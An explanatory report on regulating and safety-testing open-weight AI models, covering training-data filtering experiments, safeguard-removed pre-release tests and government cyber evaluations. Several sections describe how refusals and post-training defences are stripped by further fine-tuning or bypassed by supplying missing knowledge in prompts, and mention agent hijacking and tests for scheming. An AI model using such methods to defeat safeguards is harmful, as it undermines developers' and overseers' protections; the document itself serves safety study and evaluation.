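No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, as Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported in September. Federal rules require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate AI images within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues note, but that duty covers images, not models.

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026, which TechTarget identifies as Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order gives federal agencies two main tasks. They must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They must also design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to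 a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Officials previewed the framework to selected companies on August 4, but the White House did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. Axios relied on unnamed people familiar with the contents, who said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

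The exclusion of open models is therefore well reported, but outsiders cannot check its wording, and the exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Even an extended framework would depend on developers' cooperation. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

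The government reviews closed models but not open ones, even though checking a model before release matters more for safety when the model is open.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so it covers a few large developers. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

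China's main rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Özcan and colleagues report that they apply to both open and closed models but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures place less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose a person living in the EU fine-tunes an open-weight text model with 24 billion parameters to refuse less, then uploads the result to Hugging Face for free. The fine-tuning data is 100 million tokens.

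By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP here. Even the lowest fallback threshold, a third of 10²³ FLOP, is more than 2,000 times higher. The person would have to fine-tune on about 230 billion tokens to reach it. The parent model is also unlikely to be classified as having systemic risk on compute alone, because a model with 24 billion parameters would need about 70 trillion tokens of training to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

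| Rule | Effect on this derivative | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider duties | None attach, because the modification is far too small | Much heavier fine-tuning, or a Commission decision to look beyond compute |
| EU ban on abusive imagery | Does not reach a model that produces only text | Adding image generation, especially inside an app |
| UK image-generator offences | None, if nobody made or adapted the model for such images | Adapting it to help people create them |
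| US voluntary framework | None; it covers closed models | An extension to open models, which would still be voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | None; the model is far below the threshold | Nothing realistic at this size |
| China's Interim Measures | Probably none, since the person runs no service in China | Offering the model as a service there |

The AI Act covers models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free releases. A hobbyist may therefore fall outside the rules on providers however much compute they use, while someone who uploads the same file to advertise a paid service may be covered. It is unclear whether UK prosecutors could treat an upload from abroad as supply in the UK if the uploader is not British.

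Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required that chatbot users be told they are talking to an AI. This duty would apply to running the model as a public chatbot, but not to uploading it.

The person therefore has no legal duty in the EU to test the derivative, write a model card for it or warn anyone that it refuses fewer requests. Only the parent model's licence or Hugging Face's rules could require any of these.

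## Experiments on filtering training data

The EU's rules require developers to summarise their training data but do not specify what to exclude. Filtering training data is the safeguard best suited to a model with reduced safety filtering, because it does not depend on the model refusing requests. Researchers have tested it by training otherwise identical models on data with different text removed. It effectively reduced specialised biological knowledge in fairly small models. The evidence for larger models is weaker, and hacking ability has been harder to reduce.

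### How a filter works

A pretraining dataset can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers sort them in stages, starting with the stage that needs the least compute.

In these experiments, filtering starts with a program that searches every document for a list of terms that are common in hazardous writing and rare elsewhere, such as the names of certain viruses or laboratory techniques. Documents with few or none of these terms stay in the dataset. The search takes almost no compute, but it cannot distinguish a paper on making a virus more dangerous from a hospital leaflet about the same virus.

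The documents that the word list flags then go to a classifier, usually a small language model that the developer has trained on examples labelled hazardous or harmless. The classifier gives each document a score, typically between 0 and 1.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more of the hazardous documents but also more of the harmless ones, and no threshold separates the two cleanly because dangerous and useful science share so much vocabulary.

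The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a dataset has 500 million documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 2% of the rest.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 500,000 | 499,500,000 |
| Removed | 475,000 | about 10 million |
| Left | 25,000 | about 489.5 million |

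The filter correctly keeps about 98% of harmless documents, but they are so much more common than hazardous ones that it still discards about 21 of them for every hazardous one. Losing 2% of the dataset is tolerable because the developer can replace it with other text. However, the losses are concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous one, so a model could lose much more than 2% of its training text on medicine or microbiology.

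The 25,000 hazardous documents the filter misses matter most if they repeat one another. A fact that appears in only one hazardous document has a 5% chance of getting through. If 20 documents contain the same fact and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. One surviving copy may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, but a filter is more likely to remove rare facts than facts people write about often.

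The developer could lower the threshold. If that raised the catch rate to 99% and the share of harmless documents removed to 5%, only 5,000 hazardous documents would remain, but the filter would also remove about 25 million harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint work of EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, reports the most detailed public test of filtering for an open-weight model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of mostly English web text. The last 50 billion tokens, a stage developers call annealing or mid-training, contained a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer text.

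One model was trained on the whole dataset and the others on filtered versions, with some of the remaining text repeated so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Any difference in knowledge should therefore come from the missing documents, not a shorter training run.

The researchers targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge" rather than actual weapons instructions. This proxy knowledge consists of facts about biology that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless themselves. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote for this purpose. Using a proxy let them publish their models and methods, but their scores do not directly measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

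The researchers made the word list by having Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as relevant. After checks, 6,178 terms remained. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

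The classifier was meant to keep those harmless documents from being removed. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples, including scientific papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, since the same facts can appear on the web in any of those forms. They set a very low threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

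The main experiments compared two filters. The "strong" filter discarded every document the word list flagged, or 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5%.

Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation used in training, even when the researchers ran both steps on the whole dataset, and took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The makers of WMDP had already done the expensive work. The expert-chosen papers came from them, and they had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. A developer who wanted to filter a subject with no such collection would have to pay experts to assemble one.

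| Model | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | Varies by test |

The two measures of hazardous knowledge gave different estimates of how much the models retained after filtering. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. But test-taking tricks can inflate these scores. For example, always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, though some clues may remain. In the other format, the researchers measure the probability the model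 assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. This is probably the better measure of what the models knew, because it leaves less room for tricks. The filtered models did about as well as guessing in this format.

Filtering barely changed general knowledge. The strong filter lowered scores by half a percentage point on average, and the model with the weak filter did slightly better than the unfiltered one. These averages cover common sense, reading and school subjects, so they would reveal little about any damage to a specialist field such as virology. The researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

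None of these models had refusal training, so their low scores reflect missing knowledge rather than refusals. This is the study's most useful finding for a developer who wants to publish a model that rarely refuses.

### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two defences that can be added after the main training run. The first, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer alters the model's internal activity to draw out harmful answers, then trains the model against them.

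As long as nobody altered the weights, these defences did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. When the researchers trained the models further on biology papers related to biological threats, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the defences added afterwards withstood. In earlier studies, other researchers had consistently undone such defences within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

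Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in the models that relied on circuit breaking, but it did not appear in the filtered ones. Someone who adapts a model to a company's documents could therefore unintentionally restore dangerous knowledge that its developer believed was gone. Filtering removes that risk because the model never learns the knowledge in the first place.

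The likely explanation is that training after the main run mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work describing the change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. A little more training can remove the wrapper. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from scratch, which takes more text and time.

How much protection this gives is debatable. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. Their longest tests took about 17 hours on two chips, and 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the text in the original training run. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text, since dangerous material is harder to assemble than the proxy papers in WMDP. This is plausible for an amateur, but a state or a trained biologist may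 already have the material, though they also have less need of the model. O'Brien and colleagues did not test how the quality of the text affects the result.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

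### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer well on their own, but they and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

This is a serious gap now that many models are agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single abstract with an obvious answer, though less convincing for a stack of technical papers that a novice could collect but not understand, since people use language models to explain difficult documents.

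Models with circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the range of attacks best. But no model withstood further training combined with a prompt that supplied the missing text. Anybody who downloads the weights can do both, so combining the defences makes an attack slower and harder but does not prevent it.

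The operator of a closed service could use this weakness to its advantage by training a model without hazardous biology and then giving vetted researchers access to a database containing it. An open-weight developer cannot restrict access in this way, because it cannot check who is supplying the documents.

### Filtering by AI companies

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models but tested fewer ways of getting around the filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtered model scored 30.8% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, compared with 33.7% for an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered data.

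Anthropic described this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same calculation, the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 50% of the lead on multiple-choice questions. These figures do not show that one filter was better, because the tests used different questions, Anthropic's unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the company chose a threshold at which performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not measurably decline.

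In the Anthropic study, the team tested six classifiers, ranging from simple word matching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written description of harmful content. The team had no labelled documents, so it compared the classifiers on examples that language models had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

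Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team used the small model and added the larger one as a second check. Models trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues think real web documents differed too much from the invented examples. The small model alone worked best. A high classifier score is therefore weak evidence that filtering has worked, and a developer who cites one should also test the finished model.

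Anthropic did not test whether further training or a well-chosen prompt would restore the missing knowledge, and left both questions for later work. This omission is minor for a company that keeps its weights private, but it would leave out the most important test for an open-weight release.

A more precise filter might preserve more harmless knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* and the Anthropic study both removed whole documents, so one hazardous paragraph could cause an entire textbook chapter to be removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and Stanford removed individual tokens instead.

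The least encouraging result for biology, cited by Casper and colleagues, comes from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who also tested altered versions of the model for worst-case abilities, found one form of filtering ineffective. The result is difficult to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI, like other large developers, has not said precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how it judged success. The filter may have missed too many documents, or the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, may have inferred some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

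A developer of a large model therefore cannot assume it will get the same result as *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* leaves the effect of model size to future research. Its models were also weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio questions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without filtering intended to reduce its hacking ability. The model belongs to a family with about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

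*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of the model's development. The company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and further training makes successful behaviour more likely. It removed the security material from both stages before the release but kept the general coding tasks.

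It then ran both versions on an in-house test. For each task, the model had up to three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
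| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have improved on its predecessor by 57 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still more than twice as successful as Kimi K3.

Even that small effect is uncertain. All four scores exactly match a test with 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. They would also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks, but if there were only 21, the two versions differ by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody else can rerun it.

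The filtering also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so filtering could not remove anything that K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. The Kimi result is therefore evidence about filtering data in the later stages, and a developer that filtered out hacking material from the start might do better.

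TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot released the weights in early November. On December 8, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AISI, reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June at hacking three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest network.

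Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Faisal also reports that AISI used Moonshot's online service, so it tested the released model, but apparently not a downloaded copy. The test could not measure the effect of filtering the training data, because an outsider would need the version trained without filtering for comparison.

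AISI's result fits the principle Moonshot gave for the release. The company said it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need access, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Because Moonshot was judging the model against what already existed, the release may have been acceptable by its standard whether or not the filtering worked.

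An outside test could at least check the improvement over Kimi K3. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used the ExploitBench benchmark to assess that model's ability to develop exploits (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Running the same benchmark on K3.1 Pro would show how much of the jump from 33% to 81% appears outside Moonshot's own test.

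Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same kind of comparison. Release guidance could reasonably include this. Developers should also state the number of tasks and give both versions' scores on ordinary coding, so that readers can see how much the filter reduced ordinary coding ability, if at all.

### Why knowledge is easier to filter than skill or willingness

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering succeeds in some areas and fails in others. Their account of scientific knowledge matches Thinking Machines' hypothesis that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. Toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't depend on any particular fact. Rudeness, threats and compliance appear throughout ordinary writing, so a model can still learn them after a developer removes the worst examples.

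Two other groups have produced evidence for the second half of this explanation. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, then gave the models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models that had been trained on the harmful text. Both groups suspect that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models further and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist later training either.

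Hacking seems to fall in between. The details of a particular software flaw are facts, which a developer could in principle remove from the training data. But exploiting a flaw also takes the ability to read code, guess how it will fail, test the guess and try again. Every good programmer has those skills, and a developer cannot filter them out without ruining the model for programming.

Moonshot's test also gave the model much of the information it needed, since each task came with the program's source code and a short hint. This resembled the questions in *Deep Ignorance* that included the relevant abstract, where filtering made little difference. The setup was realistic, because real attackers usually have access to the software they attack. It suggests that filtering will remain a weak defence against hacking even if developers do it earlier and more thoroughly.

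This explanation is still a hypothesis. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models on multiple-choice questions about one area of biology. A much more capable model might work out the missing biology from general knowledge, as Kimi seems to do with missing security lessons. The weak gpt-oss result could be an early sign of this, or it could just be the result of a poor filter.

For a developer planning a lightly filtered model, the evidence still favours removing only a few kinds of training data. Filtering out specialised knowledge of biological threats offers real protection and has few drawbacks. There is much less protection to be gained from removing hate speech, crime fiction or violent language, and doing so may make the model worse at recognising such material.

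### Image models

Image generators need a different kind of filtering, because the training images can be illegal. The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and developers trained early versions of the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset. Outside checks confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, people had been downloading and altering models trained on the original for two years, and nobody could correct those copies. Each image records the abuse of a real child, so the 5% miss rate in the earlier illustration would be unacceptable here, even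 though a thousand images are a tiny fraction of five billion.

Developers can find many of these images without looking at them. Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a program can compare each image in a dataset with that list. The list works like the word list in a text filter, but causes far fewer false alarms. This method misses images that nobody has reported yet. Developers need a classifier to find those, but most cannot lawfully hold the examples needed to train one, so they have to rely on tools from specialist organisations.

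An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so a model trained on both ordinary photographs of children and adult pornography may be able to produce child abuse images even if its training data contained none. Thorn therefore advises keeping images of children and adult sexual content out of the same dataset.

In practice, the developer has to remove either sexual material, for a general image model, or children and anyone whose age is in doubt, for a model of adult imagery. The second option applies to a lightly filtered image model and calls for a very cautious threshold. A classifier that estimates age will make many mistakes with people in their late teens and early twenties, so the developer should expect to discard many lawful images of young adults.

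Later fine-tuning could still teach a model what its developer left out, and the legal limits on testing make it hard to measure how much training that would take. Developers of image models have good reasons to separate the two kinds of material, but they have much less evidence about how long the protection lasts than developers of text models have for biology.

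## Pre-release tests with safeguards removed

A developer who has filtered the training data still has to find out what the finished model can do. Developers of open-weight models have often judged the danger by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this rate describes only the released version, which attackers can modify so that it no longer refuses. Some developers therefore run safeguard-removed tests, which measure what a non-refusing version can do.

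### Why refusal rates say little

A model can learn to refuse far more requests without losing hazardous knowledge. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports results for Apertus 1.5, a pair of models built by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL with the supercomputing centre CSCS. The smaller model was tested after each stage of post-training on a set of difficult prompts, many of which sound more harmful than they are. It refused 3.6% of them after the first stage and 81.5% by release. Over the same stages, its score on WMDP, the full hazardous-knowledge question set that includes WMDP-Bio, rose from 51.7% to 53.4%.

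The project also publishes a copy of the model from each stage, including versions that rarely refuse requests. The final version's refusal rate does not apply to those versions.

A model's refusals can completely hide what it is able to do. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. A version that Wallace and colleagues modified to comply scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

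Refusal rates also depend on how the tester words the request. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, without the malicious framing, and it refused none of them, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Either result alone would misrepresent how far the model will help with hacking.

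In a safeguard-removed test, developers or outside testers prepare a private version of the model that no longer refuses requests, sometimes with extra training in the field they are worried about, and compare it with the original and with other models. This test is still useful for a lightly filtered model, which is meant to refuse few requests, because the model may still refuse some and may improve with training that an attacker could afford.

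### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most thorough of the published tests before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to train one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for hacking.

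They wanted to know whether either version reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3.

| Biology test | Expert score | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
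|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

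SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran its own tests. The altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High and that its release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. The result that fits this conclusion least well is from the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over other open models even before OpenAI altered it. The models could not have memorised these protocols because none of them was online.

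OpenAI deliberately made the comparison unequal, though, by giving its own model extra training and a web browser but giving the three other open models neither. Its results therefore probably exaggerate the altered gpt-oss's lead. When Wallace and colleagues tested the original gpt-oss without a browser, on most of the tests at least one other open model matched it or came close.

The test also checked the effect of data filtering. OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related training data as gpt-oss, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once neither refused. Measuring refusal rates could not have revealed this disappointing filtering result, which the previous section discusses.

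In the hacking tests, removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused the tasks. Extra training raised its score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string) by less than the margin of error. The trained version scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

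Most of the failures came from the model wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

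OpenAI improved the study after showing a draft and some unpublished details to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. In response to one, it added a test on lab protocols that were not online. This was evidently TroubleshootingBench, so the result least favourable to release came from a test that reviewers had asked for. OpenAI declined to use stronger agent software in every test because it expected little gain.

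### Inkling and Apertus 1.5

Thinking Machines tested more kinds of harm than OpenAI but published much less about the results. Its own staff tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small on weapons and hacking, on a broad range of other misuse, and on harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones. The paired prompts covered 17 languages and included images and audio.

Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide and people with eating disorders.

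Finally, Thinking Machines made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking with them. It reports that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

That conclusion may well be right, since the company does not present Inkling as a frontier model. But its release policy gives no scores and does not name the models used for comparison, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were. The test was also less demanding than OpenAI's because, as the company describes them, the altered versions had learned to comply, not to get better at biology or hacking.

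The Apertus team's procedure is the easiest for a university group to copy. Before the October 2026 release, testers questioned every candidate model by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has less training text, a different alphabet and many speakers in Switzerland. For scenarios with a malicious user, they also tested versions that did not refuse requests. The safety lead then submitted the full results and a recommendation for the release decision.

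Three Swiss organisations also had early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking ability, the federal Spiez Laboratory tested knowledge of weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk.

Xu and colleagues report that the non-refusing versions wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but that none of these instructions gave enough information to build a weapon at home or added to what was already on the web. The team left biological and nuclear weapons out of its scenario because a home attacker would lack the equipment or materials. Orange Cyberdefense found the models much less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models.

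The team used scenarios based on Swiss Supreme Court rulings to test whether the models would help someone commit sexual abuse. The models produce only text, so the test avoided some of the legal limits on making abuse images. The non-refusing versions were no more helpful to an abuser than altered models of the same size that people could already download.

Some of the evidence is weak. The testers could not produce propaganda that escaped free online AI detectors, but few people run a detector on what they read on social media. The team also described the results of the manual tests in words, without reporting how many cases it tried or which result would have blocked the release. The main strength of the tests is that they could affect the release decision, because the team ran them on candidate models and reported the results before release.

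### What outside testers found

Governments have also tested open-weight models, sometimes after their developers said little about the risks. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking (hidden instructions that turn an AI agent against its user). CAISI tested all three and published its findings on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the weights were released.

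CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. CAISI kept the model's built-in refusals on throughout, so it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

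The outside test of Kimi K3 came earlier in the release. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on July 23. They had time for only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One test was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Another was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The figures come from NIST, except for the US average on ExploitBench, which comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

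| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code it chose on the target, of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes had switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure full ability, so the public versions of those models would have been less willing to help. The difference in usefulness to an attacker can therefore be smaller than the difference in ability.

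The one complete attack also took place under favorable conditions. The institutes gave Kimi K3 initial access to the network, which had an intentional route through it and no defenders, and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. TechInformed observes that the result does not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack real corporate networks. Moonshot later published the weights.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after its weights were public, too late to affect the release. Kimi K3 was assessed before its weights were published, so Moonshot could still have withheld them if the result had been alarming. A developer could plan for a longer interval between assessment and release, and agree in advance what finding would delay publication.

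### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus team all justified their releases partly by marginal risk. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the best one available. If a new model is no better for harmful purposes than models people already have, withholding it protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful model.

The argument is sound for a single release if the comparison is fair. A fair comparison needs more than test scores, because a model that scores the same as its rivals might be cheaper to run, easier to alter or less prone to invent facts. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make it easier to cause harm.

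The weakness appears over a series of releases. Developers rarely require a new model to be no better than the best existing one. They accept one that is close, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100, the best open model scores 40, and developers may publish any model that scores up to five points above the current best.

| New model | Best open score before release | New model's score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
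|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 54 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 54 | 59 | 5 | 19 |
| E | 59 | 63 | 4 | 23 |

Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, yet the best open model's score has risen from 40 to 63. If experts had judged 60 to be dangerous, no developer's assessment would have stopped the score from passing it. Model E passes 60 with one of the smallest increases in the series. A single careless developer could produce the same result faster by immediately releasing a model that scores 63, and everyone else could then match it without adding any marginal risk.

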